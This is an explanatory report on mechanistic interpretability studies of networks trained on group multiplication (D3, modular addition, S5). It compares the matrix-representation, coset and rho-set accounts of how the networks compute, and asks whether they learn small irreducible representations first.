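# Whether neural networks learn low-dimensional representations first, and how universal those representations are

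## What would it mean for a network to learn the smallest representations first?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. It is usually hard to say what structure the numbers end up with, or which parts of it appeared first, because nobody has a list of the possible structures. Group multiplication is one of the few tasks where such a list exists. A group is a set of reversible operations that combine with one another, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. Networks trained to combine these operations turn out to compute with the group's irreducible representations, a finite family of matrix-valued building blocks, each with a definite size. This makes it possible to ask precisely whether networks learn the smaller blocks before the larger ones, and whether separately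 trained networks end up with the same blocks. Published answers to both questions conflict, partly because "small" and "first" each have several meanings in this literature.

### A network small enough to take apart

Most of the theory, and many of the experiments, concern a two-layer network. The network receives two elements of the group, g₁ and g₂, and has to produce their combination. Each input is usually a one-hot encoding, which for a group of six elements is a list of six numbers with a 1 in that element's position and zeros elsewhere.

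A neuron multiplies each input number by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. One common activation function replaces negative sums with zero, and another squares every sum. The curve can't be a straight line, because layers that only multiply by weights and add are equivalent to a single linear map. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that no linear map can multiply group elements if the encoding averages to zero.

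With one-hot inputs, a neuron's work is little more than a table look-up. It looks up one number for g₁ and another for g₂, adds them, squares the sum, and spreads the result over the possible answers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, write the score of a candidate answer j as

$$f(g_1,g_2)_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_m\,\xi_m(j)\,\big(\theta^1_m(g_1)+\theta^2_m(g_2)\big)^2 .$$

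Here M is the number of neurons and $a_m$ is the overall strength of neuron m. The network's answer is the j with the highest score. Each neuron has three lists of weights, $\theta^1_m$, $\theta^2_m$ and $\xi_m$. Each list has one number per group element, so group theory applies to them.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, such as the average squared difference. Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The weights start at random values, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same task, data and architecture but different starting weights. Experimenters often train on part of the multiplication table and test on the rest. Chughtai, Chan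 and Nanda (2023) trained on 40% of it in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Networks trained this way often show grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training examples.

### The six symmetries of a triangle

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries. You can leave it alone (the identity), turn it by 120° or 240°, or reflect it in one of the three lines that run from a corner to the middle of the opposite side. Doing any two of these in succession has the same effect as one of the six, and each can be undone, so they form a group, called D3. Reflecting and then turning gives a different result from turning and then reflecting. Groups in which the order of operations matters are called non-commutative, or non-Abelian, and D3 is the smallest of them.

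A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that the matrices multiply as the elements do: $\rho(gh)=\rho(g)\rho(h)$. For the triangle, the ordinary matrices for turning and reflecting the plane will serve. MathWorld's *Dihedral Group D_3* lists all six, but two of them generate the others. Writing r for the turn by 120° and s for one of the reflections,

$$\rho(r)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt]\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

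Multiplying them in the two possible orders gives

$$\rho(r)\rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt]-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(s)\rho(r)=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt]\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

which are the matrices of two different reflections, as they should be.

D3 also has representations by 1×1 matrices, which are single numbers. The sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the two rotations, and −1 to the three reflections. It respects multiplication because two reflections in succession make a rotation, and (−1)(−1) = 1. The trivial representation, which every group has, assigns 1 to every element, so it is useless for computing.

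A representation is reducible if a single change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks along the diagonal, because it then consists of smaller representations. Otherwise it is an irreducible representation, or irrep. Its dimension is the number of rows in its matrices. The two-dimensional representation of D3 is irreducible. Splitting it would require a line through the origin that all six operations preserve, and a 120° turn preserves none. With complex coordinates, the turns do preserve two lines, spanned by (1, −i) and (1, i), but the reflection s swaps them, so there is still no line that all six operations preserve.

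D3 has no other irreps. The squares of the dimensions of a group's irreps must add up to the size of the group, and the three irreps above already give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Caltech's *Irreducible representations* derives this rule from a space with one axis per group element, on which each element acts by shuffling the axes. This representation contains every irrep as many times as its dimension, so an irrep of dimension d takes up d × d of the space's dimensions.

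Matrices depend on the choice of coordinates, so mathematicians usually identify an irrep by its character, the sum of the diagonal entries of each matrix, which does not. For D3 the characters are:

| Irrep | Identity | Two rotations | Three reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Different rows are orthogonal when each column is weighted by the number of elements in it. For sign and the two-dimensional irrep, the sum is 1·2 + 2·(1·(−1)) + 3·((−1)·0) = 0. The lecture notes *Representation Theory of Finite Groups* (2010), which treat the same group as the reorderings of three objects, use this rule to find the last row without writing down a matrix. With a as the unknown entry for reflections and b for rotations, orthogonality with the first two rows gives 3a + 2b = −2 and −3a + 2b = −2, so a = 0 and b = −1.

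A character is largest at the identity, where it equals the dimension. In the sign row, the rotations also reach that maximum, so the sign irrep does not distinguish rotations from the identity. A network that used only this irrep could compute whether the answer was a rotation or a reflection, but not which one. The two-dimensional irrep is faithful, meaning that it gives each of the six elements its own matrix. Small irreps are simpler, but some of them cannot solve the task alone, so it is far from obvious that training should favour them.

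### Splitting a list of weights by irrep

Each of a neuron's three lists has one number per group element, six in the case of D3. The irreps supply six basic patterns for such lists: the trivial pattern, the sign pattern, and four more from reading each of the four matrix entries of the two-dimensional irrep across the group. Any list of six numbers is a mixture of these patterns in exactly one way. The group Fourier transform finds the mixture. In the form that Marchetti and colleagues use, the part of a list x that belongs to the irrep ρ is

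$$\hat x[\rho]=\sum_{g\in G}\rho(g)^{\dagger}\,x(g),$$

where † means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. The result is the Fourier coefficient of x at ρ. It is a single number if the irrep has dimension one and a d × d matrix if it has dimension d.

Take a neuron whose list holds 1 for the identity and each rotation and −1 for each reflection. Its coefficient at the sign irrep is 6, and its coefficients at the other two irreps vanish. It is purely a sign neuron. A one-hot list behaves in the opposite way. With its 1 at the identity, it has coefficients 1, 1 and the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so all the irreps are present and none stands out by the strength of its coefficient. (He and colleagues divide every coefficient by the size of the group, which changes the numbers but not the comparison.)

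### Modular addition and its frequencies

The best-known task in this field is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which sums wrap round after reaching some number n: on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The numbers 0 to n − 1 with this addition form the cyclic group $C_n$. Its irreps are

$$\rho_k(g)=e^{2\pi i kg/n}=\cos\frac{2\pi kg}{n}+i\sin\frac{2\pi kg}{n},\qquad k=0,1,\dots,n-1.$$

Each of these is a point on the unit circle in the complex plane. Multiplying two such points adds their angles, so multiplication on the circle reproduces addition on the clock. The frequency k is the number of full turns the point makes as g goes once around the clock. The group Fourier transform here is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. There are n irreps, all one-dimensional, so the squares of their dimensions sum to n, the order of the group, as required.

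Other papers describe the same frequencies as two-dimensional. The smallest case that shows why is n = 3. If a single number represents one step, its cube must be 1. The only real solution is 1, which gives the trivial representation. The complex numbers add two more, ω = $e^{2\pi i/3}$ and its complex conjugate ω̄. Representing a 120° turn nontrivially with real numbers therefore takes a 2×2 rotation matrix. In Caltech's comparison of the characters, the rotation matrices have (2, −1, −1), which is the sum of (1, ω, ω̄) and (1, ω̄, ω). The two-dimensional real irrep is thus a pair of one-dimensional complex irreps, with frequencies 1 and 2. For general n, frequency k pairs with n − k in the same way.

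A network's weights are real numbers, so the two members of a pair always appear together. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in a plain-language account of their results that a trained neuron holds a wave $\alpha\cos(2\pi kg/n+\phi)$, with one frequency, one strength α and one phase φ. The dimension of this wave is a matter of convention: it is two if we count in real matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues do, and one if we count in complex matrices, as Marchetti, Kunin, He, Wang and their co-authors do. The complex count is the better default for a study of size because it separates the cyclic case from cases where two dimensions are unavoidable. In D3, for example, the reflections combine frequencies 1 and 2 into a single block that cannot be split in either number system. In this report, "dimension" without a qualifier means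 the complex count.

The cyclic group has a serious limitation as a test, however. If n is odd, all its non-trivial irreps have the same dimension, which is one over the complex numbers and two over the reals. In addition modulo 113, a standard benchmark, the 56 pairs of frequencies therefore all have the same dimension, and one-hot inputs also give them coefficients of equal strength. If a network learns frequency 7 before frequency 30, the order may reflect its random start, but it isn't evidence for or against a preference by dimension. A different encoding can make some frequencies stronger than others, but that orders them by strength, not dimension. If n is even, the irrep that alternates between 1 and −1 has real dimension one while the other non-trivial irreps have two, but over the complex numbers they all have dimension one.

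Non-commutative groups avoid the problem, because they always have at least one irrep of dimension greater than one. The groups in the experiments differ a good deal in how sharp a test they offer:

| Group | Elements | Dimensions of the irreps |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$, addition modulo 113 | 113 | 1 (113 times) |
| D3, symmetries of a triangle | 6 | 1, 1, 2 |
| $D_{59}$, symmetries of a regular 59-sided polygon | 118 | 1, 1, and 2 (29 times) |
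| $C_7\rtimes C_3$, a non-commutative group built from two cyclic ones | 21 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| $S_5$, reorderings of five objects | 120 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 |

In every row, the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the number of elements in the group. With $D_{59}$, one can test little beyond whether a network learns the sign irrep before the other 29 non-trivial irreps, which are all two-dimensional. So much of the argument about order relies on $S_5$ because its non-trivial irreps have four different dimensions.

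### Four things called low-dimensional

When researchers call what a network has learned low-dimensional, they may mean the dimension of an irrep or another quantity.

Another is the number of irreps a network uses. The $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed in most detail used two of the six non-trivial irreps, sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, so its input weights occupied 1 + 16 = 17 of 120 directions. But a network that uses few irreps can still use large ones. A network that used only the six-dimensional irrep would use fewer irreps than this one, but its input weights would occupy more directions (36).

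The rank of a single neuron's Fourier coefficient is another, separate quantity. A non-zero matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of one row, so one column and one row of numbers describe the whole matrix. He and colleagues prove, for squaring neurons whose outputs start small, that each neuron almost surely ends up with one irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different irrep) and that its coefficient there has rank one. This simplifies the coefficient, but it applies to large irreps as much as to small ones. In a commutative group the rank-one result is trivial, since the coefficient is a single number and any non-zero number has rank one.

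Finally, "dimension" can mean the dimension of the shape that a network's activations (the outputs of its neurons) trace as the input varies. As the input g goes around a clock, the pair (cos 2πkg/n, sin 2πkg/n) goes around a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane. With five frequencies, the points sit in a ten-dimensional space but still lie along one closed loop, so one number is enough to give a point's position on it. Studies of large networks, where no list of irreps is available, often use this kind of dimension. A low value reflects the inputs as much as the network, and it does not identify which irreps, if any, underlie the activations.

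### Three things called first

"First" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the order in which irreps appear during one training run, how often each irrep appears across many runs that differ only in their random seed, or the share of the finished network's neurons used for each irrep.

In the $S_5$ network of Chughtai and colleagues, the irrep learned first ended up with far fewer neurons than one learned later. They tracked the correlation between the network's output scores and the character of each irrep. The one-dimensional sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. At the end of training, 7 of the 128 neurons belonged to sign and 119 to the standard representation, while the remaining two never activated. A single run can't show how often networks learn each irrep across seeds, so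 the same researchers trained 50 networks to measure this.

None of these three measures captures preference alone. Share of neurons partly reflects how many neurons an irrep needs. Chughtai and colleagues count at least four for the sign circuit they found, and suspect that multiplying larger matrices takes many more. Dividing by the number of matrix entries (one for sign, sixteen for standard) gives nearly equal shares, 7 and about 7.4 neurons per entry, but one network is weak evidence for a general rule. Frequency across seeds ignores when an irrep is learned, so one that every run learned last would still get a perfect score. Order of acquisition ignores whether an irrep is kept. Some of the smaller networks in the same study learned the sign irrep early and then discarded it late in training, freeing capacity for a larger irrep that generalised better.

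### Strong and weak universality

Whether separately trained networks end up with the same irreps is part of a wider question called universality. It matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which uses a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. In that field, features are the quantities a network represents internally, and circuits are the sets of weights that compute with them. In group tasks, the irreps are the features.

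Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they share a general algorithm or family of features, but that the particular members vary between networks. If two networks both learn addition modulo 113 by adding angles, but one uses frequencies 3, 20 and 41 and the other uses 7, 15 and 52, weak universality holds for the pair and strong universality fails.

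The difference matters because taking a network apart is slow, so researchers often do it on one small model and hope the findings carry over to the large models people use. If strong universality fails, a complete account of one network isn't enough to know what another contains; the $S_5$ network above has two of six possible circuits. If weak universality still holds, studying many networks could yield what Chughtai and colleagues call a "periodic table" of features, some of which would appear in any given network. If weak universality also fails, small models are much less useful as guides to large ones, and Chughtai and colleagues suggest shifting effort to automated tools that work directly on the large models.

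A preference for small irreps would be one reason for different networks to learn the same ones. Chughtai and colleagues expected that, if strong universality held, networks would learn simple irreps over complex ones. Still, neither strong universality nor learning small irreps first implies the other. Every network might begin with the smallest irrep and then differ in which large ones it adds, or all might finish with the same set after acquiring it in different orders. Papers sometimes use the same word for these different claims. Marchetti and colleagues write that their theory establishes a form of strong universality, by which they mean that networks acquire irreps from lower to higher dimension. This is a claim about order within a run and leaves open whether all networks finish with the same irreps. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* describes networks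 of different architectures as "universally" learning one general algorithm, which is closer to weak universality.

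## How does a trained network use representations to multiply group elements?

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm called group composition via representations, which works for any finite group. It composes two elements a and b using an irrep ρ.

1. Replace a and b with their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices. Because ρ respects the group's multiplication, the result is ρ(ab).
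3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹), the matrix of the operation that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, the trace, is the score of c.

The score is therefore the character $\chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and the character takes its maximum value, d, which is the dimension of the irrep. Multiplying any element of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The character is the trace of the matrix, which is the sum of its d eigenvalues, so it equals d only if they all equal 1, and then the matrix is the identity matrix. A faithful irrep therefore gives the maximum score only to the right answer, while the sign irrep gives it to half the candidates.

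Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a network. Step 1 is a table look-up, and step 3 is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), with the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) stored as fixed output weights. The network needs its activation function for step 2, the only step that multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

### Modular addition as a special case

Take a clock with five hours, a = 2 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each hour is a turn of 72°, and the two inputs become rotation matrices for 144° and 288°:

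$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.81&-0.59\\0.59&-0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.31&0.95\\-0.95&0.31\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.31&-0.95\\0.95&0.31\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is a rotation by 72°, which is the matrix that represents 1. The trace of a rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle, so the score for candidate c at frequency k is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/5).

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
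|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer a lead of 1.38. Together they give it a lead of 5, because both peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. On a clock with 113 hours, frequency 1 alone would give a lead of about 0.003, so a network gains a lot by combining several frequencies.

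This is also the algorithm that Nanda, Chan and colleagues had found in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in different notation. As Chughtai and colleagues recount, that earlier work took apart a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on addition modulo 113. For a handful of frequencies ω, the embeddings, which are the vectors the network looks up for its inputs, contained cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb. The neurons contained cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b), and the output scores had the form cos ω(a+b−c). The step from the embeddings to the neurons uses the school identity

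$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$

which is the top-left entry of a product of two rotation matrices. In matrix form, the same recipe extends to groups that have no sines and cosines to offer.

### Multiplying with neurons that only add

The networks of Chughtai and colleagues use the activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, known as ReLU. A ReLU neuron adds its two inputs and clips the result, so it isn't obvious how it could multiply. For two signs s and t, each 1 or −1, there is a trick:

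$$|s+t|-|s-t|=2st.$$

Each absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the two absolute values take four. The seven sign neurons in the $S_5$ network follow this pattern. Four respond when the two inputs have the same sign and raise the scores of candidates with sign 1. The other three respond when the signs differ and raise the scores of candidates with sign −1. Neurons that square their input can multiply any two numbers, because (x+y)² − (x−y)² = 4xy.

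Chughtai and colleagues could read the sign circuit directly from the weights, but not the computation done by the 119 neurons that handle the four-dimensional standard irrep. They suspected that these neurons use some efficient scheme for multiplying matrices. Much of the later dispute is about what these neurons do.

### The evidence from one $S_5$ network

Each reordering corresponds to a 5×5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates. All 120 matrices leave the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and the standard irrep is how they act on the four-dimensional space perpendicular to it.

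If the network runs the proposed algorithm, its scores should be a mixture of characters. Chughtai and colleagues correlated the scores with each character over all pairs of inputs and all candidates. The correlation was 0.509 with the sign character, 0.767 with the standard character and zero with the other four. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squared correlations can be added, and the sign and standard characters together account for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with the best mixture of these two characters, the loss on unseen examples fell by 70%, so the part of the scores that the algorithm leaves out was apparently noise.

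The weights are consistent with this. The embeddings lie within the 17 directions that belong to these two irreps, as does about 94% of the variance of the output weights. Removing the remainder lowered the loss by 12%, while a network that kept only the remainder did no better than guessing.

In the standard neurons, the representation of the product, ρ(ab), explains only 11.3% of the variance. ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately explain another 76.7%, and none of these terms explains the remaining 12.1%. Chughtai and colleagues removed these components from the neurons' activations one at a time to see which ones the output depends on. The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so spreading the probability evenly over 120 candidates gives a loss of log 120, or about 4.79.

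| Change to the neurons' activations | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000238 |
| Remove the components for ρ(a) and ρ(b), or the remainder | no change |
| Remove the product in the standard irrep | 7.55 |
| Remove the product in the sign irrep | 0.0009 |
| Substitute the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 0.0000007 |

Without the standard product, the network does worse than guessing. Without the sign product, the loss rises almost 400-fold but still corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the right answer, so the network can find the answer using the standard irrep, and the sign irrep makes it more confident.

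Similar measurements during training help explain the network's grokking. In the first 2,000 epochs, it memorised the training examples. From then until about epoch 87,000, it gradually shifted to the general algorithm on those examples, with no visible improvement on unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen examples rose only afterwards, as the memorised solution faded. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The timing of a jump in accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show when a network learned an irrep.

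These removals show that the output depends on the product ab through the directions of two irreps. It is less clear that the network computes the output by multiplying matrices, because many other functions of ab lie in the same directions. One example is the yes-or-no answer to "does ab move object 1 to place 5?", with its average subtracted.

### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, argued that the networks answer questions of this kind. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the 720 reorderings of six objects, using Chughtai and colleagues' architecture.

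Their account relies on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In the symmetries of a triangle, the identity 1 and one reflection s form a subgroup, because doing s twice gives the identity. Multiplying each member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. If r is the 120° turn, the cosets of this subgroup are {1, s}, {r, rs} and {r², r²s}, which divide the six symmetries into three pairs. The reflection s leaves one corner in place, so both members of a coset send that corner to the same position. (Multiplying from the other side gives right cosets such as {r, sr}, which are different pairs because rs and sr differ.) Similarly, in $S_5$, the 24 reorderings that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

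A neuron can test whether the combined reordering belongs to this coset without representing any matrices. Suppose the first input moves object 1 to place j, and the second, which acts next, moves whatever is in place k to place 5. The combination moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron looks up 6 − 2j for the first input and 2k − 6 for the second, each of which is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. Their sum is 2(k − j), which is zero exactly when the combination is in the coset.

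ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so this neuron responds only when k is greater than j. A second neuron with reversed weights responds when k is less than j. If either responds, object 1 has not gone to place 5, and the output weights favour the candidates that put it elsewhere. There are 25 such tests, one for each object and place, and together they identify the reordering.

The neurons fit this description closely. For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups (156 in $S_5$ and 1,455 in $S_6$) for the one whose cosets best explained its values. The neuron's score is the sum of its variances within those cosets divided by its overall variance, so a neuron that is constant on every coset scores zero. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below one millionth. Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged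 in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

Two teams could see different algorithms in the same kind of network because, for the standard irrep, the two algorithms can produce identical scores. The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place is the trace of the 5×5 matrix for abc⁻¹, and the standard character is that number minus 1. The right answer agrees with ab on all five objects and scores 4. The closest wrong answers agree on three and score 2, since two reorderings can't differ in only one place. A network that only counts shared cosets will therefore have scores that correlate with the character. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this and conclude that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication, including the removal experiments, fits the coset algorithm equally well. They couldn't reproduce the rest of the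 evidence. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no look-up tables of matrices in the weights and no matrix multiplication in the neurons.

They also point to facts that matrix multiplication doesn't explain. Almost every neuron is constant on cosets, although any mixture of the sixteen entries of the standard matrices would make an acceptable standard neuron. (Chughtai and colleagues had already noticed that the embeddings of their $S_5$ network cluster by coset.) The output weights of neurons that use the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons that only use related subgroups, such as the reorderings that fix object 1 and those that fix object 2, although these neurons often share an irrep.

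### An experiment that fits too many theories

Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering trained $S_5$ networks. If the account is right, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the cancellation, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs should be harmless, and it was. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then do what had required two, and this change lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

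Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these tests on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group has no subgroups apart from the identity alone and the whole group, so a network cannot solve the task by the coset method. The results nevertheless went the same way:

| Change to the trained network | $S_5$: accuracy | Modulo 53: accuracy |
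|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The improvement from switching to the absolute value has a simpler explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, the x/2 terms cancel across neurons, so replacing ReLU with |x| roughly doubles the useful signal. These experiments could have refuted the coset account, but the network's passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks that can't be using cosets pass them too.

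### Vectors that the matrices shuffle

Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices of an irrep often permute a finite set of vectors, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. In the triangle's two-dimensional irrep, the vectors from the centre to the three corners form a ρ-set, because every rotation or reflection sends corners to corners. In the standard irrep of $S_5$, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

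Let B be the set and w a further vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. There is one neuron for each pair of vectors u and v in B (or several that add up to one). Together these neurons give candidate c the score

$$-\sum_{u,v\in B}\big(u^{\top}\rho(c)\,v\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[u^{\top}\rho(a)\,w-w^{\top}\rho(b)\,v\big].$$

The matrices only shuffle B, so we can relabel the vectors and move both inputs out of the ReLU:

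$$-\sum_{u,v\in B}\big(u^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w^{\top}(u-v)\big].$$

The score now depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. Take the triangle, with corner vectors of length 1, and suppose the corners have heights 1, 0 and −1 in the direction of w. For the right answer, the overlap between u and v is 1 if they are the same corner and −½ if they are different. Same-corner pairs have no height difference, so their ReLU is zero. The six remaining pairs have negative overlaps, which the minus sign turns into a positive score of 2. A wrong answer always moves some corner onto a higher one, which adds an overlap of 1 to the sum and lowers the score. Two of the five wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1. The network therefore ranks the candidates correctly without any neuron having to compute an entry of ρ(ab). Wu and colleagues prove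 that for some irreps, including the standard irrep of $S_5$, no candidate scores higher than the right one, whatever w is.

This explains what the earlier accounts got right. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron belongs to one irrep, which is true because its weights come from that irrep's matrices. The neuron is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, because elements that send a vector to the same place give that vector the same height. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example are the heights of five vectors. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights has both properties if and only if it comes from a ρ-set in this way.

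Neither property implies the other. The standard character belongs to a single irrep but isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than the identity. Conversely, adding 1 to all five values for one input and subtracting 1 from all five for the other wouldn't affect the coset test, but both lists of weights would then contain some of the trivial irrep. The weights of real neurons contain none of it, and the coset account doesn't explain why. In a ρ-set, the five vectors add up to zero, so their heights must too, which rules out any contribution from the trivial irrep.

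Modular addition needs separate treatment. Wu and colleagues draw on work by Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), who found that the neurons for one frequency have many different phases and together approximate an integral. The resulting score for c is proportional to

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the character from the original algorithm. The first is a by-product of using ReLU, and it is zero when a and b are half a turn apart at that frequency. Such a network needs several frequencies, even when each is faithful, because each fails on different pairs of inputs.

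### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Since two plausible explanations had passed their own tests, Wu and colleagues looked for a stricter test. A complete explanation should make it possible to prove how accurate a network is without running it on every input. Their program takes a trained network and builds an idealised copy that follows the proposed explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the copy scores the right answer above the others, and an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. Wherever the margin exceeds that limit, the real network must also be right. With ρ-sets, the idealised copy is symmetric, so checking one input is enough to cover all 14,400.

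They applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. All of them were in fact about 100% accurate.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The guarantee from ρ-sets varied widely around its average. It was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. Many of the failures occurred because the vector w varied from neuron to neuron or because some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Nobody has a full explanation for the 45 networks with a defect, although their neurons also belong to single irreps and are constant on cosets. The share without a full explanation is larger for $A_5$, the group of 60 reorderings of five objects that have sign 1, where 78% of the networks had one of the defects.

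The guarantee of zero for the coset explanation is weaker evidence against it than it seems. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only reflect a clumsy proof. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. They did not get a useful guarantee from the original matrix algorithm either, so it remains unclear how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

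### What an irrep costs in neurons

The ρ-set account also implies a measure of size that differs from dimension. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so its cost is the square of the number of vectors in the set. For the irreps of $S_5$ of dimension greater than one, the smallest possible sets give these costs:

| Irrep | Dimension | Vectors | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
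| One of the five-dimensional irreps | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The sign irrep needs fewer neurons than any of these. Its smallest set has two vectors, and Wu and colleagues describe a shortcut that uses two neurons and a fixed adjustment to the output scores.

Standard times sign has the same dimension as standard but needs four times as many neurons. Its matrices are the standard ones with a minus sign for every odd reordering, so a set that contains a vector must also contain its negative, and five vectors become ten. One of the five-dimensional irreps needs fewer neurons than this four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps by number of vectors, rather than by dimension, matches how often they appeared in the 50 runs of Chughtai and colleagues.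 Those networks had 128 neurons, too few to form a complete circuit for either of the last two irreps in the table.

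## Which representations do trained networks learn, and in what order?

Many, but not all, networks trained on $S_5$ learn only the sign and standard irreps, as every network would if only the number of neurons mattered. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks of 128 neurons for 250,000 epochs each, varying only the random seed. They counted an irrep as learned if the correlation between its character and the network's final scores exceeded 0.005. This threshold is low, since both correlations in the network they analyzed in detail were above 0.5.

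| Irrep | Dimension | Faithful | Lead of the right answer | How many of the 50 networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | no | 0 | among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | yes | 2 | among the two most common |
| Standard times sign | 4 | yes | 3 | fewer |
| Each of the two five-dimensional irreps | 5 | yes | 4 | about as many as standard times sign |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | yes | 5 | none |

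The lead is how far the right answer's score would be above the highest wrong answer's score if the scores were exactly the irrep's character. Networks most often ended up with two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

The networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, and the reverse-engineered network learned it almost 50,000 epochs before the standard irrep. After sign, they did not learn irreps strictly in order of dimension. An irrep learned late can visibly affect performance. In one run, the loss on unseen examples fell once the network had learned the standard irrep and its memorised solution began to fade. The loss then levelled off while the network learned a five-dimensional irrep, around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

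### Why the sign irrep comes early and is not enough

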